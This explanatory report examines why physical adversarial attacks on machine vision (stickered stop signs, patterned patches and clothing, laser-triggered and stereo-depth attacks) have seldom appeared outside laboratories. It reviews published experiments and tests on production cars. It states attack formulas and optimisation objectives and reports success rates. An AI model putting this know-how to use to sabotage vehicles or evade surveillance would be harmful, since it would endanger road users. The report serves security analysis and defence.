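# Why physical adversarial attacks on machine vision have been rare outside the laboratory

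## What physical adversarial attacks are and what was predicted

A physical adversarial attack is a change to an object, a person or the lighting of a scene that makes a machine-learning system misidentify what its camera records. The best-known example is a stop sign with a few stickers, which a computer classifies as a speed-limit sign although drivers still recognise it. Researchers have built such attacks since 2016 against models that recognise road signs, pedestrians and faces, and many people expected criminals or terrorists to use them. According to the public record, hardly any have. In most known cases outside the laboratory, people or armies were trying to hide themselves, often by crude means.

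Several explanations could account for this. The attacks may work on research models but fail on real products. They may work well enough but gain attackers too little to be worth the trouble. Or they may happen without anyone noticing. All of these could be partly true.

### From image to decision

A camera turns light into a grid of pixels, each stored as a few numbers between 0 and 255. A neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable parameters, takes that grid as its input. Developers train the network by running thousands of labelled pictures through it and adjusting the parameters until its outputs match the labels. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for policymakers from Harvard's Belfer Center, explains that the network learns patterns of pixels that go with the label "stop sign", such as a large red area and the shapes of four letters, but has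 no concept of a sign beyond them. The patterns still work in sun, in shade and at odd angles if the training pictures included those conditions. They may fail under a variation that nobody thought to include, and an attacker can choose from endless such variations.

A classifier takes a picture of one thing and scores each possible label. Cars and surveillance cameras need a detector, which also finds where objects are in the picture. YOLO v3, a widely used detector, proposes many boxes in a single pass and gives each one a confidence that it contains an object, along with a probability for every class. It then discards boxes that score below a threshold.

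A self-driving car passes the detector's output to software that plans and steers, and the car may carry lidar (a laser rangefinder), radar and GPS besides its cameras, as the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab pointed out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017). An error in one model's output (a component-level error) may therefore never cause an error in what the whole car does (a system-level error).

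### Adversarial examples, in pixels and on the street

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or chosen so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Many researchers use the term more narrowly. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applies it to images modified so slightly that a person may not notice, and the American standards agency NIST (2025) likewise describes adversarial examples as similar to the original sample. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) prefers the broad sense, which depends on the attacker's intention regardless of the size of the change. The choice of definition affects what counts as an attack outside the laboratory, where attackers don't have to keep their changes subtle.

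The simplest recipe, which Kurakin and colleagues call the "fast" method, fits on one line:

X′ = X + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(X, y))

Here X is the original image, y its correct label, and J a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase J. The method uses only this direction, moving every value by the same small amount ε. Each shift is tiny, but they all push the network toward a worse answer, unlike random noise of the same size.

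Suppose an attacker wants to interfere with a self-driving car at a junction with a stop sign. To compute the gradient, the attacker needs the car's own model, including its parameters. An attack that uses this access is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model, though they may be able to submit pictures and observe the answers. Black-box attackers usually rely on transfer, which means they build the pattern against another model, perhaps one trained on similar pictures of signs, and count on the car's model making the same mistake. If stickers on the sign cause the car's detector to report no sign at all, that is a hiding attack. If a poster on a nearby wall causes it to report a stop sign where there is none, that is an appearing attack. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), an early study of both, uses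 the terms "disappearance" and "creation" attacks. Stickers that turn the stop sign into a speed-limit sign are neither kind of attack, because the detector still finds the sign but gives it the wrong label.

Adversarial attacks would be of little concern for road safety if they required editing pixels. To alter an image after the camera has taken it, an attacker must already have access to the car's computer, and someone with that access can cause trouble more directly. Changing a sign requires only access to the street. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who has no control over the vehicle but can modify the objects it depends on.

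Physical conditions make the attack harder. A camera may not pick up perturbations that are too faint for people to see, printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and nobody can control what stands behind the sign. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, note that a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake on a dry road. A single fixed pattern therefore has to hide the sign from at least that far away and keep hiding it in most video frames as the car approaches and the sign's apparent size and angle change.

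### The photographs of 2016

Before 2016, work on adversarial examples for neural networks assumed an attacker who could give the model a digital file directly. Nobody knew whether adversarial images would still fool a model after being printed and photographed. To find out, Kurakin and colleagues took pictures from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and computed adversarial versions against Inception v3, an image classifier whose parameters they had in full. They printed the clean and altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and ran the cropped photographs through the same classifier.

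Each test used 102 images. With the fast method at ε = 16, the largest setting, the classifier's first guess was right for 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images and 79.8% of the photographed clean ones. Because the classifier also got about a fifth of the clean images wrong, the attack accounts for about 43 percentage points of the 64% error rate on the adversarial ones. When the researchers used only images on which the digital attack had already succeeded with high confidence, accuracy on the adversarial photographs fell to 5.1%.

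More refined attacks did worse when printed and photographed. One method alters the image in many small steps towards whichever label the network rates least likely. It cut accuracy to 1% on the digital files, but accuracy on photographs of the printed images rose back to 60%, not far below the 71.1% for clean photographs in the same test. Subtle perturbations depend on exact pixel values, which the camera does not preserve.

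The team also showed some printouts to a phone app running a different classifier, and the app's label changed for some of them, including a picture of a washing machine. This demonstrated a black-box attack, but Kurakin and colleagues gave no success rate for it and said they had not studied the transfer of physical examples in detail. The experiment did not involve a solid object, a moving camera or any decision based on the label. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues had meanwhile printed adversarial patterns on spectacle frames to fool face recognition, so the idea had more than one origin. But the photographs showed that an attacker would not have to break into the computer first, as had been assumed.

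### What people predicted

One successful trial is enough to prove that an attack is possible. A prediction that attacks will happen also depends on a product failing the way the research model did, someone having a reason to make it fail, and there being no easier way to achieve the same result. Much of what people wrote between 2016 and 2020 predicted attacks on the grounds that they were possible, without considering these conditions.

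The researchers themselves mostly claimed only that such attacks were possible. Kurakin and colleagues wrote of "potential security threats" and concluded that they had demonstrated "the possibility" of physical adversarial examples. Eykholt and colleagues, who made the famous stickers, wrote that such patterns "could lead to severe consequences" for autonomous driving, and said one of their aims was to raise awareness of risks that future systems might face. In a Q&A published with the work, they said the attack "would most likely not work as-is" on existing self-driving cars. Zhao and colleagues made a stronger claim after attacking detectors outdoors at up to 25 metres. They concluded that such examples "can be a real threat" to autonomous cars and surveillance cameras, although they had tested only the detectors, not any car's response.

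Press coverage varied in accuracy. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars* for Fortune, quoted the researchers' disclaimer and explained that they had trained their own model and tested no commercial system. Engadget's *You can confuse self-driving cars by altering street signs* (2017) ran under the line "It doesn't take much to send autonomous cars crashing into each other." It added that anyone with a home printer, including pranksters, could try the attack, and did not mention that the tests involved no car. Global News reported that the pattern confused the cameras self-driving cars use to navigate, but the stickers had fooled a sign classifier that the researchers built themselves.

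The most influential forecast was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a February 2018 report by 26 authors from universities, think tanks and OpenAI that looked about five years ahead. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* said that self-driving cars create "an opportunity for attacks that cause crashes" by means of adversarial examples, and illustrated this physical threat with a digital example, an image of a stop sign with a few pixels changed. That passage describes a possibility, but elsewhere the report said that novel attacks subverting physical systems were to be expected, and gave crashing autonomous vehicles as the example. It also expected attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems in general "to become more typical". It argued that this followed directly from two premises, neither of which concerns motive: the weaknesses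 remained unsolved, and AI systems would probably be everywhere.

Brundage and colleagues did make their expectations conditional on a lack of adequate defences, and they warned that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts". Less of this hedging reached the public. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the report listed "crashing fleets of autonomous vehicles" among the harmful things attackers would be able to do with such systems, and Roy Choudhury, reporting for CNBC, cited the misread stop sign as a possible cause of road accidents.

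The Belfer Center's report, which hardly hedged, opens with a terrorist who will need "only electrical tape and a good pair of walking shoes". In this scenario, tape on one stop sign causes an accident, and tape at the busiest junctions of large cities brings the transport system to a halt, at a cost of $1.50. The report called the danger "serious, widespread, and already here". In January 2021, Ben Dickson's *Adversarial attacks are a ticking time bomb, but no one cares*, published by The Next Web, described the threat as growing more imminent. Dickson had counted about 1,100 new papers on the subject in 2020, up from none in 2014, but found no adversarial attacks in the public databases of software flaws. He took their absence as a sign of neglect, though it could equally mean that there was little to record.

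Some specialists doubted the stop-sign scenario from early on. Ian Goodfellow, who had co-written the 2016 paper, joined Gilmer in asking whether an attacker who wanted to crash cars would bother with machine learning at all. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down is easier, takes no expertise and works in any light. Designers of self-driving cars already have to plan for missing signs, because wind and vandals remove them. A survey of the field, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), makes the same point and adds that the economics of such attacks "are often mistaken". In *Three Paper Thursday*, a guest post on a computer-security blog, Alex Shepherd reviewed three of the main papers. In one of them, Jiajun Lu and colleagues had tested Eykholt's altered signs on two off-the-shelf detectors, and the signs fooled neither. Shepherd concluded that anyone calling the threat imminent needed more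 credible evidence.

The technical side of the dispute went unresolved for a long time. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Fung and colleagues (2025) still wrote that it was unclear whether these attacks cause harmful driving across different driving systems and situations. Whether the forecasts were reasonable at the time is a separate question from whether they came true.

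### What counts as a field case

To check the predictions against events, this report counts an incident as a field case if it meets four conditions. The target must be a deployed system, meaning a product or weapon in ordinary use. The person responsible must be pursuing their own ends, not testing or demonstrating an attack. Something physical must have changed in front of the sensor, and the purpose of the change must be to mislead the machine.

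Each condition excludes something that often appears in lists of attacks. Researchers who put tape on a sign to see how a production car responds are testing, as were the hackers who said they had beaten the iPhone X's face unlock. Gilmer and colleagues describe pirates who crop a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter. These pirates have a real target and motive, but they alter a video file rather than a physical object. Gilmer and colleagues also found many shops selling T-shirts with speed-limit signs on them. Such a shirt might confuse a car, but its wearer doesn't intend it to.

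Intent is the hardest condition to establish. A burglar in a mask may be hiding from face recognition, a guard or the neighbours, and the police may have no reason to ask which. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to look like graffiti, so a maintenance crew that found similar stickers from a real attack would probably scrape them off and record vandalism.

Field cases also differ in what the attacker wants. The Belfer Center lists three aims: causing damage, hiding something, and making operators lose so much faith in a system that they switch it off. The first and third are sabotage, in which the attacker wants someone else's system to fail and cause harm or disruption. Hiding is usually self-concealment, in which people under observation try to keep a machine from recognising them or their property. The Belfer Center accepts that this can be legitimate, as when people living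 under an authoritarian government protect themselves from surveillance. The same technique can serve either purpose, since a hiding attack on a stop sign is sabotage and one on the attacker's own number plate is self-concealment. Successful self-concealment is much easier to miss than successful sabotage because it leaves no crash or shutdown to investigate.

*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) divides attacks on face recognition into dodging, a form of self-concealment in which the system fails to identify the attacker, and impersonation, in which it identifies the attacker as a particular other person. Impersonation, for example to open a door or a bank account, is closer to fraud.

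Finally, attackers can use an optimised pattern, computed with the help of a model, or a crude one such as a bag, mud or a coat of paint. Both fall under the broad definition of an adversarial example, provided the machine makes a mistake. If someone knocks a stop sign flat, a detector that reports no sign is correct. Gilmer and colleagues took such shortcuts as a warning that the whole framework might be missing something about security. Counting optimised patterns in the field measures how far the research has spread to attackers, while counting crude ones as well measures how many people want to mislead these machines.

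## Laboratory demonstrations

In a laboratory demonstration, researchers pick a model, compute a pattern that should make it fail, print the pattern and film it. Most of what the public knows about optimised physical attacks comes from such experiments. They leave little doubt that the vulnerability exists, but they are weaker evidence about cars and cameras in use. The researchers choose the model, camera, distances and lighting, whereas someone attacking a product cannot control most of these.

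### How researchers compute a pattern

In the 2016 experiment with printed photographs, the phone faced each sheet almost squarely. Merely rotating or shifting an image tended to make early adversarial patterns lose their effect, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) overcame this problem with a method called expectation over transformation, which searches for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views instead of in a single picture.

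Many later attacks use some version of the objective below, given here in simplified form and in the notation of the "fast" method:

maximise over δ:  E_{t∼T} [ J( t(X + M·δ), y ) ] − λ · ‖M·δ‖ − NPS(M·δ)

As before, X is the picture, y is its correct label and J is the measure of error. The attacker searches for δ, the change to make to the object.

The part that begins with E is the average error. Each t is one possible view, such as a sign farther away, a tilted camera or low sun, and T is the whole range of views in which the pattern has to work. The program can't average over every possible view, so it samples a batch of them, calculates how to change the pattern to increase the error across the batch, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats with a fresh batch. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, such as a speed limit, changes the pattern to make that label more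 likely instead of just making the right one less likely.

M is a grid of zeros and ones that cancels δ everywhere except where the attacker can put something, for example on the face of a sign but not on the sky behind it. The term λ · ‖M·δ‖ penalises large changes, which makes the result less conspicuous, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. NPS, the non-printability score, keeps the pattern to colours that a printer can reproduce. A common version measures the gap between each colour and the nearest printable one, so a fully printable pattern scores zero. Some versions also penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, because speckled patterns blur as the camera moves away.

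A single fixed pattern must work in every view in T, and Athalye and colleagues found that making it robust to a wider range of views generally requires a larger visible change. Computing the pattern also requires gradients, so the attacker needs white-box access or a substitute model.

To try the method on solid objects, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern optimised to pass for a rifle. They photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints and ran the images through Inception v3, the classifier from the 2016 experiment. It labelled 82 as a rifle, 16 as some other wrong object and 2 as a turtle. A baseball made to pass for an espresso did so in 59 of 100 photographs. The team concluded that adversarial examples are "a practical concern in real-world systems", but the turtle result supports only the narrower claim that a changing viewpoint does not protect a classifier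 whose parameters the attacker already has.

### Stop signs, spectacles and a square of cardboard

Eykholt and colleagues designed their stop-sign stickers using both simulated views and real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, because simulation can miss physical effects. They attacked two sign classifiers that they had trained themselves. In a stationary test, they photographed the stickered sign from 15 positions between about 1.5 and 12 metres away, and the first classifier classified it as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15. They then fixed a phone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 32 km/h and took every tenth frame of the video. The classifier gave the same speed-limit label in 84.8% of those frames. Against the second classifier, a similar set of stickers succeeded in 80% of the stationary positions and 87.5% of the video frames.

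The researchers guarded against one source of inflated success rates by counting a success only when the classifier read the unaltered sign correctly. Other choices favoured the attack. They cropped every image by hand to match the sign's position in the pictures used to compute the pattern. When they cropped roughly at random instead, the first classifier misread the sign as the speed limit 70% of the time and misread it in some way 90% of the time. They also counted narrow wins, such as one from 1.5 metres at a 45-degree angle, where the classifier assigned 37% confidence to the speed limit and 31% to the stop sign. A car's software might reasonably have ignored such an uncertain reading.

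In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues made patterned spectacles with which a wearer could either escape recognition or pass for someone else. They printed a frame, cut it out and fixed it to an ordinary pair of glasses, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023). *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) reports that Lujo Bauer, one of the researchers, passed for the actress Milla Jovovich. Eykholt and colleagues pointed out that pose, distance and lighting had varied little in these tests. Such conditions are closer to those at a door lock, where people stand still and look at the camera, than to those on a street.

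Hiding a person is harder than altering a sign, because people differ in build, clothing and posture while stop signs all look much the same. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) tried to hide people from the detector YOLOv2 with a printed square about 40 centimetres wide, held in front of the body. They developed the pattern by pasting it onto people in pedestrian photographs and adjusting it to lower the detector's highest confidence, in each photograph, that a box contained an object.

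When the finished patch was pasted into test photographs, the detector found 26% of the people it had found without it. With a patch of random noise it still found 87%, so most of the drop came from the pattern rather than from covering the torso. The researchers presented these figures as the share of a security system's alarms that would still go off, but they had not connected the detector to an alarm system. For the printed patch, they showed video footage and reported that it worked "quite well", but gave no success rate. The patch had to stay in the right position on the body, and it worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a different detector that first proposes boxes and then labels them.

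### The dispute over detectors

Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) that a moving camera defeats physical adversarial attacks. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres from a full-size sign. With the attack that did best at close range, the YOLO detector found 29% of the altered signs at 0.5 metres, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had almost no effect.

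The test was limited. At 1.5 metres the detector missed most of the plain signs as well, so the attack could cause few additional misses. The group had also computed each pattern for a single image, without averaging over distances. They acknowledged that a better method might exist and asked whether anyone could make a pattern that works in most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact". Researchers soon made such patterns for classifiers using expectation over transformation.

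*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, which had looked like another counterexample, on the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN. In this test, which Shepherd cited, the detectors found the altered signs in the original pictures and videos about as well as real ones. The group attributed this to the difference between classifiers and detectors. A sign classifier is of little use on its own because cars don't receive neatly cropped pictures of signs. A detector draws imprecise boxes, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place and size each time. The detector also takes in some of the surroundings. The attacked classifiers worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had fewer pixels to corrupt.

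Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector. Two months later, three of them showed one in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They optimised patterns over frames from several videos, printed three altered signs and drove past them. Faster R-CNN detected the most heavily altered sign in 78 of 209 frames and a plain sign nearby in 151 of 205. It detected a less altered sign in 121 of 185 frames, a higher rate than for the smaller plain sign beside it (109 of 187). Patterns confined to a small sticker succeeded only occasionally on signs and never on faces.

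Eykholt's group responded with a method built for detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. The method lowered the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the picture while moving and rotating the sign at random, so that the pattern no longer depended on the sign being neatly cropped. They computed the patterns against YOLO v2 and ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to measure how well the patterns transferred. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector detected no stop sign.

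| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The poster covered the whole sign, and the stickers were two rectangles. Both attacks did worse outdoors. The test closest to a real attack used inconspicuous stickers in daylight against a model the attacker had not used, and the attack failed in four frames out of five. Each recording began about nine metres from the sign, much closer than the roughly 20 metres a car at 60 km/h needs to brake.

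*ShapeShifter* (2018) described another successful attack on Faster R-CNN, with changes that a person would probably notice. By then, researchers had shown that printed patterns can fool detectors, which the Illinois group had doubted, but the patterns have to be large and conspicuous, as that group had found. That brings the attack close to the crude alternatives that Gilmer and colleagues described. Eykholt's group acknowledged that it remained an open question whether a detector error would change what a vehicle does. Others later tried altered signs on a production car, as in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019).

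### Tests on one to ten people

A more basic problem with the attacks meant to hide people was that hardly anyone had worn them. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven papers on hats, clothing, patches and eyewear designed to defeat face recognition or person detection. It considered only the physical tests and left out work on objects such as stop signs.

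The largest of the seven tests had ten participants, and two had only one. The reviewers could not establish how many people had held the patch made by Thys and colleagues, or how the researchers had controlled the test. Many participants were the researchers themselves or their friends and colleagues, and several papers did not report participants' age, gender or race. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether a shirt that hid one wearer would hide someone heavier or shorter, or someone who wore it differently. None of the papers discussed consent procedures or formal ethical approval. The two attacks tested on a single wearer were called "invisibility cloak" and "invisible mask", and both received enthusiastic press coverage.

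One wearer is enough to prove that a detector can miss a person in a patterned shirt, but estimating how often the shirt will work for a stranger takes many wearers, cameras and places. Someone needs that estimate before relying on the shirt. Several of the reviewers had heard from advocates who wanted to use these techniques in high-risk situations. So there was some demand for self-concealment, but the people who wanted it had no sound way to judge whether the tools would protect them.

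Albert and colleagues also noted that researchers may be unable to publish an attack that fails. If so, the published record makes attacks look more reliable than they are, and the Illinois group's negative results are an exception. Testing more wearers would not show whether a burglar or protester would bother to wear the patterns, because the participants in these studies wore them at the researchers' request.

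### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests defences proposed since 2019. Some find and erase suspicious regions in each image, some suppress unusually strong signals inside the network, and some train the detector on attacked images, which is called adversarial training. The designers of these defences had mostly tested them against small patches. Zhang's team found that making a patch 50% wider cancelled the benefit of one defence, provided that they had computed the patch to counter that defence.

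Clothes can carry a large adversarial pattern while looking less odd than a large board. One team optimised a single pattern against three versions of Faster R-CNN (one undefended and two defended), printed it on cloth and had a shirt and trousers made from it. Two actors wore the clothes and turned in a circle four metres from a camera. The undefended detector missed them in 96% of frames, and the nine defended versions missed them in between 65% and 98%. With either of two defences that locate and remove patches, the detector missed the actors exactly as often as it did undefended.

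The attack still depended heavily on knowing which detector was in use. Clothes optimised against the undefended detector alone hid the actors from it in 96% of frames, but from the adversarially trained version in only 5%. An attacker can optimise against several versions at once, as the team did, but all ten versions in the physical test used the same underlying detector, which dates from 2015. The clothes worked less well from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern, and against most defences they weakened with distance. Even a rate of 96% may be too low for someone trying to avoid setting off an alarm. At 25 frames a second, a person in view for ten seconds would be detected in about ten frames, and whether the alarm went off would depend on how the security software treats those detections. Only two people wore the clothes, both in their twenties and at least 178 centimetres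 tall.

An ordinary roadside patch affects every passing car with a vulnerable model, so the wrong driver may notice it first. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that is harmless until someone points a laser at the camera of a chosen car. Many digital cameras record an image row by row, so a pulsing laser can leave a coloured stripe across part of it. The team optimised the patch and the stripe together so that only the combination misleads the model. They reported an average success rate of 91.9% at 50 metres. TPatch, an earlier design triggered by sound, had reached 59% at seven metres.

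L-HAWK is unusual in this literature because it considers what an attacker would be willing to do. It argues that most attackers would be unlikely to use TPatch, because they would have to approach a moving car with a sound transmitter 30 centimetres across. L-HAWK's own laser attack removes that risk but would take a good deal of preparation. The attacker needs a camera of the same model as the car's and knowledge of the perception models behind it, and must aim the laser at the lens. If the exact models are unknown, the attacker has to rely on the attack transferring from other models. Physical details also mattered, since allowing for the way laser light scatters inside the lens raised average success from 41.8% to 94.4%.

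In April 2026, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues published a study of transfer, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They computed one patch against two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, weighting them so that neither dominated. They measured the patch's effect by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports things that aren't there. With a plain grey patch pasted onto objects in a standard photograph collection, three detectors averaged 54.2. The average fell to 28.3 with the new patch and to 32.1 with one made by the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues, so the gain over seven years was modest.

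The third detector, SSD, was the only one the team had not used to compute the patch. The patch still lowered its score from 56.9 to 32.1, so the attack did transfer. When the team computed a patch against SSD and YOLOv5 instead, SSD's score dropped to 21.0. An attacker without access to the target model therefore loses part of the effect even among well-known public detectors, and a manufacturer's private model may differ from these more than they differ from one another. Zhu and colleagues also printed the patch and photographed it on vehicles and people. They described the success rates as high but showed only pictures and reported no numbers.

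An attack published in September 2026 avoids the problem of transfer almost entirely. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, studied stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two lenses placed side by side. Software matches each point in the left image to the same point in the right image and measures how far it has shifted:

distance = (focal length × gap between the lenses) / shift

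Nearby objects shift much more than distant ones between a stereo camera's two images. If a surface has evenly repeating stripes, the software may match a stripe to its neighbour and calculate the wrong shift. For a distant object, a mismatch of a few pixels can change the calculated distance by many metres. In tests on the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, obstacles appeared up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were.

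The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle and ran their real-vehicle tests at a controlled facility. Tests at driving speeds of up to 40 km/h took place in a simulator. The attack needed no gradients and no knowledge of a particular network. The same weakness appeared in two conventional matching algorithms, three deep-learning models, a system that combines stereo vision with lidar, and a second commercial camera. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework.

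Of all these experiments, this one is the strongest evidence against the idea that attacks fail because outsiders don't know the model. It also shows an effect on a braking decision, not only on a single model's output. However, the researchers used their own site and vehicle, and the distances of 20 and 12 metres are the largest errors on one camera. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, said that such patterns also occur naturally, for example in the stripes of a fence, and called the result "a safety problem". Engineers who test stereo cameras on ordinary roads may therefore find the weakness by accident, and they have reason to fix it even if nobody ever attacks.

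## Tests on commercial products

Someone who attacks a production car usually learns the result only from the dashboard or how the car moves. Many published tests on such cars target traffic-sign recognition, a driver-assistance feature that reads signs through a camera behind the windscreen and displays them to the driver.

### Single cars, 2019 to 2022

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, engineers at the automotive supplier Harman reported what they described as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier. They could not see inside the car's sign reader and at first expected fewer than 5% of their altered signs to fool it, so they screened candidates before printing any. They used their own classifiers to generate about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs, displayed them on a television and photographed the screen from various angles and distances. They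 then ran the photographs through a different classifier. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of views, and the engineers chose a final set from these by hand. They printed the signs at full size, with changes only in shades of grey that might pass for wear or sun damage, and put them up around a test track in Israel's Negev desert.

A production car of undisclosed make drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. Around 40% of the printed signs fooled its sign reader, and they did so on almost every lap. That figure covers only the signs that had survived the screening, not the original 1,500. It also depends on how the engineers defined success. They counted a sign as successful if the car reported the wrong limit they had aimed for, or if the sign reader froze for about a minute, which they had not expected. They counted it as a failure if the car reported nothing, since ignoring a suspicious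 sign is a sensible defence, though a test of hiding attacks would count that result as a success. The engineers tested one version of one system, so their results don't show whether later versions had the same weakness.

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on a Tesla Model S running 2018 software. The lab had already broken into the car's driver-assistance computer, so its researchers could feed pictures to the neural networks and read their scores. One network uses camera images to detect rain on the windscreen. The researchers put a television in front of the car, adjusted the pattern on the screen according to the network's response, and got the wipers to start in dry weather.

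The researchers then tried to stop the car from detecting a lane marking. Patches stuck around the line removed it from the car's display, but even the smallest patches that worked seemed too conspicuous for a driver to miss. The researchers concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines. This led them to ask whether a system so good at filling in faint lines would also detect false ones. They stuck a few small markers on the road at a junction. The car, which was in Autosteer mode, followed the markers as a continuation of its lane and steered into the oncoming lane.

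In replies that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with a summary of the work, Tesla called the lane test "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over at any time with the steering wheel or brakes. Tesla also said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research. That is some evidence that nobody was using the attack, although a driver who corrected an odd swerve would have had little reason to suspect stickers. Tesla had fixed the flaw that let the researchers into the computer, but the lab mentioned no fix for the lane stickers and no test on later software.

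In February 2020 the security company McAfee published the results of 18 months of research on sign recognition. Its researchers had computed stickers that fooled a classifier that used a webcam, and they tried the stickers on two 2016 Teslas with cameras made by Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems. The cars read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph almost immediately. The researchers then tried fewer stickers and found that a single strip of black tape about five centimetres long, extending the middle bar of the 3, had the same effect. When the driver double-tapped a lever to engage cruise control, the car set its target speed to 85 mph and began to accelerate, and the testers braked well before it reached that speed.

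McAfee's team found the weakness with the help of optimisation, but a crude change was enough to exploit it. Mobileye objected that the altered sign was not an adversarial attack because it could confuse a human eye too, according to CDRinfo's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Car Into Speeding*. It does count under the broad definition, and McAfee's team found that many people who saw the sign did not notice the tape. Mobileye also said that autonomous vehicles would check their cameras against other data, such as crowd-sourced maps, according to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020).

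The weakness affected only one generation of equipment. A 2020 car with Mobileye's newest camera did not misread the sign, though McAfee's testing of it was very limited. The latest Teslas no longer used Mobileye's cameras and did not seem to read signs at all. Neither Mobileye nor Tesla announced plans to fix the older cars, many of which were still on the road. McAfee described the work as "highly academic" for the time being.

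Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested another car, a 2021 model, again of undisclosed make. They prepared two altered versions of a 40 km/h sign, one meant to keep the car from detecting it and the other to make the car misread it. The car failed to display the correct limit after passing either version. They did not report how many passes they made.

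These successes could mean that commercial sign readers are generally weak, or that researchers publish mainly when they manage to fool a car. Each team tested a single make or a single car, so their results are not enough to tell which.

### Four cars on a car park roof

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran the same attacks on four vehicle models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They borrowed or rented the cars, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year. The four models were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but the researchers did not say which four because of an agreement with the manufacturers. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

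The team focused on hiding attacks because they stop a sign reader from detecting signs, which defeats its purpose. They chose the three published methods whose physical hiding attacks had transferred between models: the detector stickers of Eykholt's group and the methods of Zhao and colleagues and of Jia and colleagues. None of the three had publicly released code, so the team rebuilt them after consulting the original researchers. In white-box tests, two of the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the originals and the third did better.

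They computed each pattern once against YOLOv5 and once against Faster R-CNN. Three methods, two models and five functions make 30 combinations, all black-box attacks.

On sunny afternoons, the researchers drove each car towards the signs at 8 km/h across the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it: before passing a stop sign, or on passing a 25 mph sign. They ran every combination three times. The cars displayed the unaltered signs correctly every time.

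The attack failed in all three trials for 28 of the 30 combinations and worked in all three for the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the three original papers.

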